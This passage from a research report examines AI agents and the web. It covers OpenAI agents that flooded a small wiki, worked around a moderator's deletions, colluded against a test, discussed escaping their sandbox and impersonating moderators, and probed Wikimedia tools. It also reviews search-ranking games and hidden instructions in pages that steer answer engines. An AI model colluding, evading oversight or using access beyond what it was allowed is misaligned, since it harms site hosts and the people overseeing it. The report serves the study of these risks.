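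It is also untested whether planted false claims spread among agents as planted wording does. Copying "R4" carries no penalty for an agent, whereas copying a wrong answer could lose it a round, so agents may check answers more carefully than labels. De Marzo and colleagues include claims about the right answer among the things an outsider could plant, but they tested only pages, names and phrasings. Testing whether false claims spread would require planting a false answer and counting the agents that repeat it.

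The copying also seems to contradict Li, Li and Zhou's finding that agents on Moltbook didn't write more like the posts they had commented on. However, the Moltbook study compared the general meaning of many later posts, while this one counted particular words on a single page. Moltbook agents also had a personality file and often a history of posts, and little depended on their being understood, whereas a note on DSEWiki was useful only if the next agent could find and understand it.

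Simon sees the episode as a social network like those people improvise when a disaster cuts off their usual means of communication, in which the agents chose their own identities and developed their own norms. The two accounts are compatible, because copying can produce norms, but they differ in how much the agents would have needed to plan. If De Marzo and colleagues are right, thousands of agents can gather on a few pages and settle on common terms without any of them organising it.

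### What it cost the wiki

The agents made DSEWiki useful to themselves for an hour or two at a time and left it in disorder. When activity stopped on 22 June, the wikis had 3,769 live pages and only 1,022 links between them. 88% of the pages had no links from other pages, and no agent had built an index, although any of them could have. On most wikis, editors do this work because they expect to come back. An agent whose sandbox would soon disappear had no such reason, and it could find whatever the other agents had just written by using the feed alone.

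The edits also filled the feed for everyone else. At 13,000 edits a week, its 100 lines covered less than an hour and a half on average, so a human edit would soon have dropped off. This probably harmed few people, because almost nobody was editing the site.

The main burden was the clean-up. By 22 June only 292 of roughly 4,000 pages had been deleted and not recreated, but the moderator eventually removed almost everything. At ten seconds a page, deleting 4,000 pages by hand would take about eleven hours, not counting the time to work out what was happening. Some agents also discussed attacking the wiki and impersonating its moderators, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

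The deletions were very unlikely to have discouraged the agents, because they came too late. A typical page received all of its edits within about an hour, but the median time from creation to deletion was about fifteen days. By then, the agents that had needed the page had long since finished their runs. Faster deletion would have interfered more, but the ZZZ copies show that at least some agents would have responded by making more pages, which would have given the moderator more work.

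### What Wikimedia found on its own sites

After reading such reports, the Wikimedia Foundation searched its own sites for OpenAI's agents and published the results on 5 October. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. The foundation found edits it believes came from OpenAI's agents, none of them on pages that general readers would see. "Almost all" were tests on practice pages. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, which the foundation thinks was an attempt to misuse the tool to fetch data from other services.

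Agents also tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts for its volunteers. Other agents used it to keep notes about their tasks, but the foundation found no sign that this led to coordination. This differs sharply from what happened on DSEWiki, for unknown reasons. Wikimedia's sites may have been less convenient for the agents, or unnecessary for their tasks. The foundation could also assess only the activity it managed to link to OpenAI, and it said that making this link was difficult.

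The agents' reading caused a larger burden than their writing. They made millions of requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's public query service. The foundation said this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

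OpenAI thanked the foundation for its "detailed findings" and said the two were analysing the activity together, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports. A day later, OpenAI told the Russian state news agency that its investigation had not so far established that its activity affected Wikimedia in May, according to RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026). These statements are consistent, since the foundation had claimed only that the agents may have contributed to the outage. Other automated crawlers also put a heavy load on Wikimedia's servers, so the agents' activity in May isn't enough to show that they caused it.

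Even without the outage, the foundation had to pay for the extra traffic and for the staff who investigated it. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, said it was "already paying for costs that come with the increased activity" (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). Greig reports that the foundation is concerned many other sites may lack the staff or money to investigate.

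### Cooperation at the host's expense

Both cases fit the account of externalities. The agents gained the use of a wiki or a database, while a moderator, a charity's staff and its donors bore burdens that neither the agents nor OpenAI had to consider beforehand. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was afterwards spending more than $500,000 a day to review records of what its agents might have done. That money pays for the company's own investigation and does not compensate the moderator of DSEWiki.

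The evidence for harmful competition between agents is much weaker, and their clearest conflict was with the moderator. Unlike the promoters in the posting contest, the agents on the test pages were not rivals, since an answer that one run had read was just as useful to the next. An agent on its fourth question apparently gained nothing by writing its answers down, so a purely selfish one might not have done it. It is unclear why so many did, partly because the investigators couldn't determine whether the tasks were part of training or evaluation.

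This was collusion in Hammond and colleagues' terms, because the agents cooperated at the expense of the test and the wiki's owner. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the investigators, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had been "persistent and clever in finding ways to collude". Better communication between the agents would probably have made the flood more effective.

The episode is also less innocent than the thirty-nine pull requests to Transformers. OpenAI almost certainly didn't want its agents to fill a stranger's wiki, but some of them recognised that a moderator was removing their pages and worked around the removals. It wasn't a spam equilibrium, because all the agents belonged to one company, which could stop them by itself. Activity on DSEWiki fell to almost nothing within a day.

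On DSEWiki, nine days passed between the agents' first successful edit and the first clean-up. The public learned of the episode only because the site's operator had kept the logs and agreed to share them. A busier wiki might have fared better or worse, since more readers would have seen the agents' pages but more editors would have been watching.

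## What does competition for search rank do to the pages that compete?

Authors who depend on a search engine for readers are rivals, unlike the agents on DSEWiki. Only one page can come first, and when one page climbs, another falls, so authors keep rewriting their pages to gain places. Website owners call this search engine optimisation, or SEO. Researchers have studied it as a game for about a decade, at first mathematically, then with students, and since 2025 with agents.

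### Two authors and a neglected topic

In the basic game, each author chooses what to write, and a program called the ranker orders the pages for each search. An author's reward is the number of readers they get. Suppose 70 readers want topic A, 30 want topic B, and each reader reads only the first result. Two authors write equally well, and each can cover only one topic. When both pages fit a search, the ranker puts each first half the time.

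| | Second author writes on A | Second author writes on B |
|---|---|---|
| First author writes on A | 35 readers each | 70 for the first, 30 for the second |
| First author writes on B | 30 for the first, 70 for the second | 15 readers each |

When both authors write about topic A, each gets 35 readers and would get only 30 by switching to B. An author who is alone on B gains readers by moving to A. Both therefore end up on A whatever they chose at first, and the 30 readers who want B find no page about it. This happens even though neither author intends it and the ranker puts a relevant page first whenever there is one.

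Suppose the ranker treats the later of two pages on A as a near-copy and sends it only 14 of the 70 readers. The later author would get 30 readers by writing about B, so they switch. All 100 readers then find what they wanted. But the rule protects whoever wrote first, even if the later page is better.

More authors would also solve the problem. With ten authors, seven can write on A and three on B, so each gets 10 readers and nobody gains by switching. A crowd of agents might therefore cover subjects that were too small to attract human authors. A topic that only one reader in a hundred wants is not worth taking for any of ten authors, but it is when 200 authors average half a reader each. This assumes that writing takes no time or money, which is closer to the truth for agents than for people.

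### Why ranking by relevance can be suboptimal

Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, studied games of this kind to test the probability ranking principle, a long-standing rule that search engines should order pages by how likely they are to be relevant. No other order serves readers better if the pages are fixed, each page's relevance doesn't depend on the other pages, and all readers value the same things. But the rule can fail when authors rewrite their pages in response to it.

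The price of anarchy measures this failure. It is the greatest total benefit that readers could get divided by the benefit in the worst equilibrium. In the example it is 100/70, or about 1.43. With two equal authors and one topic per page, the ratio never exceeds 1.5 under relevance ranking. It reaches 1.5 when exactly two-thirds of readers want A, because with any smaller share an author would rather be alone on B than share A.

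No other ranker in the model can guarantee a better ratio. The 14-reader penalty beats relevance ranking in the example only because it treats two equally good pages differently. The model rules out such unequal treatment by requiring the ranker to give authors on the same topic an equal chance.

Authors can also miss a good outcome because they fail to coordinate. Suppose 60 readers want a page on topic A, 40 want one on topic B, and two authors each pick a topic. In one equilibrium they pick different topics, and all 100 readers find a suitable page. In another, each author independently picks A with probability 0.8. They then pick the same topic 68% of the time, and on average only 72 readers find a suitable page. Two copies of one agent, with the same instructions and no view of each other's plans, could easily end up in the second equilibrium.

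The harm is more clearly due to relevance ranking when one page can cover both topics. Suppose a mixed page gives a reader 90% of the benefit of a dedicated page, because the reader has to find the right part. A relevance ranker always puts a dedicated page on A above a mixed one, so with 70 readers for A and 30 for B, both authors again write only about A.

Suppose instead that the ranker puts a mixed page above a dedicated page in 40% of searches for A. If both authors write mixed pages, each gets half of the 100 readers at 0.9 of the full benefit, which comes to 45. An author who switched to a dedicated page on A would rank first for 60% of the 70 readers searching for A and get 42. Since 42 is less than 45, both keep their mixed pages, and readers' total benefit rises from 70 to 90.

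The numbers are invented, but Ben Basat and colleagues proved that a randomised ranker of this kind does better than relevance ranking in a range of cases with two authors and two topics. In a single search, the random choice can put a less suitable page above a dedicated one, but in the new equilibrium nobody writes the dedicated page. The advantage disappears if mixed pages are poor. When they are worth no more than a third of a dedicated page, no ranker can guarantee a ratio below 1.5.

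An author who can write well on several topics may be slightly better than a specialist on the specialist's only topic. If that author takes over the topic, nobody competent is left to write on the others. The ratio can then approach 2 under relevance ranking. With two authors, a ranker that orders their pages at random when they are close in quality lowers the worst-case ratio to 1.683.

These results prove that relevance ranking can fall short, but they don't show that it often does on the real web. They describe worst cases, mostly with two authors. The model also assumes that whatever benefits readers benefits authors equally, so it leaves out authors who gain from misleading pages.

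### Does the competition settle down?

Both authors in the first example stop once they are on A. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) proves this more generally. In its model, when pages are ranked by relevance, authors who keep making changes that improve their own results always reach an equilibrium.

That guarantee can fail if authors care about what they originally wrote. In a game from *The Search for Stability* (2023), two authors start with the same document, and the ranker puts first whichever version is closer to what readers want. If the penalty for moving away from the original is large enough, no pair of documents is stable. Each author can win by moving slightly closer than the other, until the penalty outweighs the benefit of ranking first and one author goes back to the original. The other can then move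 back too, and the cycle repeats. Agents that face little penalty for rewriting pages may settle in this model, but on identical pages.

A ranker can discourage identical pages by diversifying its results. Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, analysed two common methods. The first, xMMR, fills the results from the top down and gives each remaining page the score

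$$\lambda \cdot \text{relevance} \;-\; (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{similarity to the closest page already placed},$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts. With two authors there is always an equilibrium, and their pages differ. One writes the most relevant page possible and the other finds the best alternative. With three authors there may be no equilibrium, so they could go on rewriting indefinitely. The near-copy penalty in the first example worked for two authors, and this result is a warning against assuming that such penalties work equally well for many.

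The second method, xQuAD, favours pages that cover what the higher results leave out, but it may produce no variety. If readers' interests are spread evenly around an average, every author does best by writing the same page aimed at that average. Reinman and colleagues suggest that this is because the method rewards coverage rather than novelty, so a second copy of a page still earns credit although it gives readers nothing new. They also propose rankers that score each page by the benefit it adds for readers. With these rankers, an equilibrium always exists, and if the benefit depends on novelty, the pages also differ. The proofs assume that authors know exactly how the ranker works, although search engines try to prevent this.

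### Clickbait and quality

Social feeds often rank by engagement, such as clicks and comments, instead of relevance. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can invest in quality, in tricks that attract engagement, or in both. Engagement ranking rewards both, so in equilibrium better content also uses more tricks. The paper also found a positive correlation between quality and tricks in Twitter data. A reader or ranker that treats tricks as a sign of poor content would therefore often be wrong.

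In the model, the average quality of what people consume can fall when tricks become harder to use. This is probably because tricks annoy people, so creators who use them have to offer more quality to keep their audience, and creators who give them up no longer need to. By the same logic, agents that make clickbait easier to produce would not necessarily lower average quality.

Engagement ranking can still leave users worse off overall than random recommendations would. It also produces less engagement than ranking by quality.

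### Students copied the winners

These strategies are hard to observe on the real web because pages change for many reasons and search engines keep their rankers secret. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, therefore held contests among 52 students on an information retrieval course. The contests covered 31 search queries, with one query and usually five competitors per contest. Over eight rounds, the students wrote pages of up to 150 words and saw how the previous round's pages had ranked. They earned course credit for ranking highly but didn't know how the ranker worked.

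First place changed hands often, and most students never held it for more than three rounds in a row. To see how losing pages came to win, the researchers took pages that had lost at least four consecutive rounds before winning and compared them with earlier winners on five measures, including the share of the query's words that a page used and how varied its vocabulary was. The losing pages moved towards the winners' values, whether they started above or below them. For example, students whose pages had too few of the query's words added some, and those with too many removed some.

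The same paper explains why copying is sensible for someone who doesn't know the ranker. Suppose that pages differ only in how often they repeat the query's words, and that there is one best number, with worse results on either side. If a page with five repetitions beats yours with two, the best number must be above two, but it could be anything from three up. An author who prefers to change little and wants to limit the possible regret will take a small step towards the winner, while the winner has no reason to change. Over several rounds, the losing pages become more like the winning one.

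Copying winners also appears to have worked. A program with no information about the ranker predicted which previously losing page would rank first, using only how each page had changed and how similar it was to the last winner. It classified 87.8% of pages correctly, compared with 75.3% for a rule that always predicts another loss.

Winning pages also tended to become more repetitive, probably because they used the query's words more often. The contest rules restrained copying and repetition more than the open web does. The contest ranked exact duplicates last, along with pages that people judged to be stuffed with keywords. But the students had nothing to gain from their pages except rank, while a business also needs its page to sell its own product, so it can't just copy a competitor's.

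### Agents copied them too

*CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) repeated the contests with language-model agents in place of students. Each agent received the query, its own page and recent rankings, then rewrote the page. A typical competition had 30 queries and lasted 30 rounds, with four or five agents per query. All the agents in a competition ran on the same small model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 or Google's Gemma 2. They differed only in their assigned personas, such as a student, an editor or an English teacher.

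The comparison between agents and people uses an earlier contest with 15 queries, four students per query and seven rounds. Both contests used the same ranker. Quality here is how many of three raters judged the top-ranked page acceptable, rather than spam or stuffed with keywords.

| Measure | Students | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct pages out of four by the seventh round | 3.8 | 3.75 or 3.6, depending on the prompt |
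| Wins of the most successful competitor, relative to chance | 2.62 times | 1.4 times |
| Quality of the top page, out of 3 | 2.05 to 2.15 | 2.3 to 2.7 |

In all three competitions, consecutive winners became more alike as the rounds went on, and so did the top two pages. The agents' pages were more alike than the students' throughout, which the researchers take as a sign that agents copy winners even more than people do. However, the number of distinct pages barely differed between agents and students.

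The design may also explain much of the difference. Agents that run on the same model write in similar ways even without copying. For each query, they also all started from the same page and were instructed to stay close to it. A fairer comparison would mix agents from several developers.

How much the agents copied each other depended most on which model they ran on. In games with five Gemma agents, only about half the pages were still distinct by the end, while Llama agents copied less. Agents that saw complete rankings copied more than those that saw only pairs of pages. When the researchers told the agents not to copy each other, more pages were distinct, but raters found the top pages slightly worse and less relevant in most rounds. Copying had apparently spread useful features as well as making the pages alike.

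Changing the ranker made almost no difference. All three rankers in the experiment scored pages only by how well they matched the query, so none rewarded an author for being different. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, in which the ranker determines what authors do. In other work that Reinman and colleagues cite, diversifying the search results did reduce imitation.

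The agents in these contests only followed prompts, but Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, trained agents to compete. They had a model write several versions of a page, ranked the versions, and trained the model to prefer the highest-ranked version to the lowest. In a second method, the training examples came from contests between copies of the model, so the agent could also learn how rivals respond. The trained agents consistently beat the prompted ones, even under rankers that were not used in training.

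This training depended only on rank. If a ranker has a weakness, such as a preference for confident wording, an agent trained this way will tend to learn to exploit it, whether or not that helps readers. The agents don't need to know the ranker's formula. They only need the order of the results, which anyone can get from a public search engine.

The evidence is narrow. Moshe Tennenholtz and Oren Kurland of the Technion, an Israeli university, co-wrote the studies of all these contests and much of the theory, so independent replications would be valuable. The models had fewer than ten billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and wrote pages of about 150 words.

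### Competing for citations in AI answers

An AI answer engine retrieves several pages, writes an answer from them and cites some as sources. Rewriting pages to win these citations is called generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Unlike ordinary SEO, GEO aims to influence a language model, which may follow instructions hidden in a page.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested such instructions on Bing and Perplexity. They asked each engine to recommend one of four competing products and varied how many of the product pages contained manipulative text. The sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma. Each had an incentive to add this text, but when all of them did, they pushed all the products down.

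The result is old for a fast-moving field, and the test used 50 artificial web pages about fictitious cameras, books and news. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, says the experiments show competitors interfering with one another but do not establish an equilibrium on the real web. It recommends testing each method with none, a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the pages using it, and measuring the effect on other pages too.

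Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (*C-SEO Bench*, 2025) had already varied adoption in this way, using methods without hidden attacks. They collected over 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents covering retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. A model then rewrote pages to sound more authoritative, read more simply or include statistics and quotations, among other changes. They measured success by how many places earlier the answer engine cited the rewritten page.

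With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the answer engine, only three of the 60 combinations of method and subject in the results table (54 according to the paper's text) produced a statistically significant gain. The best method, which put a summary for the model at the top of the page, moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 places, but 61% of them stayed where they were and about 13% fell. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain, and every method lowered the average position of retail products.

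Moving a retail page to the front of the list the model reads raised it by 2.77 places, nearly eight times as much as the best rewrite did. That list normally comes from an ordinary search engine, so the older competition for search rank still influences which pages an answer engine reads first.

The gains also shrank as more sites used a method, and approached zero when all of them did. This is partly because the positions of ten ranked pages always add up to 55, so the average position can't improve. Like the promoters in the posting contest, all the sites would put in extra effort and none would gain on the others. The benchmark measures positions, but not whether the rewritten pages or the answers became worse for readers.

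Sites may keep rewriting their pages even if the average gain is zero, because a site that stops alone may fall behind and some methods will work better than others against a given set of rivals. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) already presents an optimiser that takes the competing documents into account and repeatedly tries combinations of rewriting strategies to find the one that makes a page most visible.

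### What repeated rewriting does to a page

Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, simulated a seller that used an automated optimiser to rewrite its product pages for five rounds, while the platform warned its model about manipulated sources. The first edits were mild, but after the early rounds the pages had accumulated unsupported claims and invented details. They were worse than the originals, and answers based on them were less useful than answers based on untouched pages. The platform's warning became less effective as the seller adapted.

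A stronger penalty might seem the obvious remedy, but the same paper explains why a platform may choose a weak one. In a simplified version of the game, the best strength for the penalty is

$$\frac{B - \rho H}{D},$$

or zero if this is negative.

$B$ is the immediate benefit of the penalty, measured by how quickly it reduces citations of the seller's manipulated pages. The term subtracted from $B$ is the harm to good pages, which grows with $\rho$, the correlation between quality and manipulation. $H$ is larger when the platform cares more about wrongful penalties, when quality counts for more in the engine's choice of sources, and when quality and manipulation vary more between pages. $D$ is positive and limits how far the penalty should go.

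If good pages are usually the heavily optimised ones, $\rho$ is high, and when $\rho$ is above a certain level, the platform does best with no penalty. The positive correlation that *Clickbait vs. Quality* found on Twitter suggests that this could happen in practice, although posts on a social network may differ from pages that compete for citations.

### When competition improves pages

The contests are much better evidence that competition makes pages alike than that it makes them worse. In the student contest, the quality of the top page rose slightly over seven rounds, from 2.05 to 2.15, but the raters often disagreed, so the rise may be noise. The agents wrote better pages than the students from the start, but the quality of their pages showed no clear trend with four competitors and fell slightly with five.

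Competition is most likely to help when a page can move up the ranking only by becoming more useful. Xu and colleagues tried to create this incentive by subtracting credit for useful facts from a page's suspicion score. A page earns credit when a rewrite makes facts supported by the original version more prominent. For earphones, these could be eight hours of battery life, sweat resistance and the weight of each earbud. Phrases such as "industry-leading" earn no credit and may count as signs of manipulation. The answer engine reads the less suspicious pages first but doesn't remove any.

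The scheme was tested on three sets of queries with three answer engines and five optimisation methods. In every setting, it had the best combined score for protecting answers and preserving sellers' visibility, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points. Sellers could keep their visibility by stating facts instead of inventing praise.

The scheme can reward false claims, because it checks a rewrite only against the earlier version of the same page. A seller whose original page overstated the battery life would earn credit for displaying the false figure more prominently. The platform also needs a copy of the page from before the rewrite, which it won't have for a new page that an agent has optimised from the start. The simulation has one seller facing one platform, so it doesn't show what would happen if thousands of sellers' agents competed to display the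 same few facts.

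## What happens when AI systems search and cite text written by AI?

AI now writes many of the pages that AI search systems could cite, so a system may be reading text written by a model much like itself. The process forms a loop. Someone asks a model for an article, or an agent writes one unprompted, and it goes online. A crawler copies the page into a search index. When a user asks a question, an AI search system searches the index, reads perhaps ten pages and writes an answer that cites some of them. Someone then turns that answer into another page.

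The first three steps can take less than a day. In February 2026 the BBC's Thomas Germain published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship he had invented. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reported that Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, but Claude was not. A person wrote that page, but an AI-written page could spread the same way.

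This loop differs from model collapse, in which a model gets worse because its training data include the output of earlier models. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) illustrates model collapse with a die. In ten rolls, the chance that no 2 comes up is about one in six. If that happens and you reweight the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Models trained on a sample of other models' text lose rare words and ideas in a similar way.

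Retrieval, the step in which a system looks up documents before answering, does not change the model. AI-written text affects answers sooner through retrieval than through training, because nobody has to train a new model. The effects may also be stronger, because an answer draws on a handful of pages instead of much of the internet. They should be easier to undo, since a page stops influencing answers once it is removed from the index.

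### Retrieval collapse

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) describe a two-stage decline in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. During "dominance", well-made AI pages fill the top results while the answers still look good. During "pollution", misleading pages get into the results too.

The three researchers, at the South Korean internet company Naver, took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages that people have marked as relevant. They collected ten pages per question through Google, then had a small model, GPT-5-nano, write 20 more, each combining a random selection of the original ten. They added these one at a time, so the AI share of the pool rose from zero to two-thirds. Two rankers ordered the pages, one by matching keywords and the other using a language model. A model then answered each question from the top ten pages.

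| AI share of the pool | AI share of the top ten (keyword / model ranker) | AI share of citations (keyword / model ranker) | Correct answers (keyword / model ranker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 68.2% / 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% / 45% | 56% / 53% | 69.5% / 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% / 76% | 77% / 79% | 69.1% / 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% / 80% | 87% / 82% | 67.7% / 70.2% |

In the last round, each AI page was about twice as likely as an original to reach the top ten. In the 33% row, the pool held only five AI pages per question, and on average more than four of them reached the top ten.

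Accuracy held up because the AI pages were digests of the originals and contained the correct answer more often. A judging model found it in 67% of them, compared with 52% of the pages from Google. A typical question needs only one correct fact, and a good digest preserves it. But the sources were no longer independent. By the end, about eight of the top ten pages were retellings of the same ten originals, most of which no longer appeared. If several originals shared a mistake, many of the retellings could repeat it, which would look to a reader like wide agreement.

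Yu and colleagues inferred the loss of variety from the share of AI pages instead of counting independent sources. This is reasonable here only because every AI page came from the same ten originals. They also told the writing model to act as a search optimisation specialist and use distinctive keywords from the originals, so the pages' success reflects optimisation as well as AI authorship. The same small model wrote the pages, ranked them in one of the two set-ups and answered the questions.

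To test pollution, the team generated clickbait pages and replaced names and numbers in them with plausible wrong ones. The model ranker kept nearly all of these pages out of the top ten. With the keyword ranker, they filled as much as 24% of the top ten places, but the answering model almost never cited them. Accuracy with the keyword ranker fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. With 1,000 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the fall may be partly noise, as may the small rises in the table.

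Yu and colleagues conclude that dominance creates the conditions for pollution, but they tested the two separately, starting from the ten original pages each time. No answer became a new page, so the experiment covers only part of the loop.

### Do search systems favour AI-written text?

AI-written pages could rank higher in search results even without keywords chosen for ranking. Neural retrievers convert questions and passages into lists of numbers and find the closest match. Dai and colleagues first reported in 2023 that these retrievers tend to rank an AI-written passage above a human-written one with the same meaning, which researchers call source bias. One proposed explanation was that retrievers give higher scores to predictable wording, which AI text usually has.

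Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result with four retrievers, then noticed that all four had been trained on MS MARCO. They therefore tested retrievers before and after that training, on two collections in which every human passage had an AI-written version. Before the training, Contriever scored human passages higher, by 19.9% and 17.7% of the average score in the two collections. Afterwards it scored the AI versions higher, by 25.5% and 22.6%. E5 strongly favoured AI text in one collection and human text in the other before the training, and favoured AI text in both afterwards.

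*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern more widely. Five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured AI text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Eight other retrievers gave mixed results. The preference remained when the researchers lengthened the AI passages, which tend to be shorter.

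They trace retrievers' bias towards AI text to the training examples. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and use slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection, and AI text differs from human text in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to reward these features will favour AI text even if its training data contained none.

Predictable wording by itself explains very little of the bias, though. Across 57.6 million pairs of questions and documents, its correlation with the retrievers' scores was no stronger than 0.033. Xion and Nejdl tested the same explanation using the retrievers' internal representations and found agreement with relevance close to chance. The bias therefore seems to come from training, but it is still unclear which features of the text trigger it.

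Keyword search systems don't consistently prefer AI or human text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). The keyword ranker in the retrieval-collapse experiment still promoted AI pages, presumably because the model that wrote them had been told which words to use. These laboratory tests compare passages by their text alone, whereas a public search engine can use other signals, such as how many sites link to a page.

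### When a model reads its own answers

In 2026 the marketing firm Graphite simulated the whole loop of AI systems searching and citing text written by AI. Its *AI Search Collapse* covers 1,528 runs with 1,019 questions, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Graphite sells advice on visibility in AI search, so it gains when companies worry about what AI systems cite. Druck and Smith, who wrote the academic version, are Graphite's chief AI officer and chief executive. The firm did publish its raw data.

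Each run began with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. A model answered the question ten times from those pages, then expanded one or more of its answers into articles, which became sources for the next round. In one design, the new articles replaced every source at once. In another, one article replaced one source per round. In the third and most realistic design, each article joined a pool, and a search tool chose the ten most relevant passages.

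Graphite counted a comparison question, such as one about the best restaurants in a city, as collapsed when all ten answers named the same items. It counted a request for advice as collapsed when every sampled pair of answers said essentially the same thing. The table shows results for GPT-5.2 Chat.

| Design | Comparison questions collapsed, start → end | Advice questions collapsed, start → end |
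|---|---|---|
| All sources replaced each round | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| One source replaced each round | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| New articles compete in a search | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

Overall, 79.6% of runs ended in collapse. After the model had read just one article based on its own answer, 23% of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29% when all the sources were its own. Without such articles, the answers varied only as much as random sampling would produce.

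Chance partly determined which items survived. Graphite asked for the best Twitch streamers in nine runs and ended with a different list each time. When it asked about video games, every first-round answer named *Half-Life*, but by the tenth round none did. A chance choice in an early answer can therefore persist in later ones, much as the first writer on a DSEWiki page could set the wording for later agents.

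The model cited 38.9% of its own articles that were available to it, but only 9.4% of the AI-written originals and 7.4% of the human-written ones. It also rated its own articles as better answers, since they addressed the exact question. But even among sources it had given full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, it cited 38.2% of its own and 13.3% of the others.

The answers narrowed because a model was reading an expanded version of its own answer to the same question, not because of AI text in general. Nearly 40% of the original sources for the comparison questions were already AI-written, yet only about 3% of those questions had collapsed at the start. After Graphite controlled for quality, AI authorship made no difference to how often a source was cited. Graphite couldn't tell how many real pages resemble a model's own answer in this way. Pages that marketers produce for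 AI search may come close, since they target particular questions and a few popular models write many of them.

The simulation also makes collapse easier than it would be on the web, because no new human-written pages arrive and the question never changes. Graphite tested whether answers became alike but didn't test whether they became wrong. It also left out factual questions, for which everyone should get the same answer. As Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* points out, people don't want variety when they ask what time a store closes. The loss of variety matters for questions about taste or judgement, where a restaurant that drops out of every answer may lose customers for no good reason.

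### How much of the web is AI-written?

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used only English pages from the same archive. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* counted newly published English articles. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports the only available estimate for search results, an older one by Graphite.

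| What was counted | Date | AI-written share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crawlable pages | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Crawlable pages only in English | August 2026 | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English pages | July 2026 | 10% | Pew Research Center |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | Pew Research Center |
| New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% | Graphite |
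| Articles ranking in Google Search | 2025 | 14% | Axios |
| Pages ChatGPT cited for Graphite's questions | June 2026 | 43% | Graphite |

None of these figures separates autonomous agents from people who use AI tools. Some, including Visokay's, also count human text that AI has edited.

The detectors make two kinds of error. They flag some human pages, and they miss some AI pages. If a detector flags a share $f$ of all pages, catches a share $s$ of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share $w$ of the human ones, the true AI share is

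$$p = \frac{f-w}{s-w}.$$

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They measured false flags on pages from before 2022, when almost no web text came from AI. Their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages, although its makers' benchmarks had suggested about 1%. In tests, it caught about 72% of fully AI-written text in English but only 36% in other languages. If it flags a quarter of a group of English pages, the true share of AI-written pages is about 30%, but if the pages are bilingual, all the flags could be false.

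Pew Research Center reports the share of pages that Open Pangram flagged, without correcting for the detector's errors. Missed pages can't explain why Pew's figure for English, 10%, is so much lower than Visokay's. Even if the detector missed a third of AI pages and never flagged a human one, Pew's figure would rise only to 15%. The two teams probably set different thresholds or selected different kinds of pages. Pew's 35% is also hard to generalize, because Pew found a publication date on only 10% to 15% of pages, and these aren't a random sample.

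Graphite used three commercial detectors, which wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed at most 2% of AI articles on average. But it measured the miss rate on articles written entirely by three known models, which are easier to detect than edited ones. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near one half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found growth speeding up, from 4.6 percentage points a year to 8.1. Both may be right, since Graphite counts new articles, while Visokay and colleagues count everything online, including the pages of small businesses.

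Most of that growth is on sites that few others link to. The AI share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, 11.6% on the most connected, and about 6% on American government and university domains. A search engine that gives weight to links would therefore show a smaller share of AI text than the web as a whole contains.

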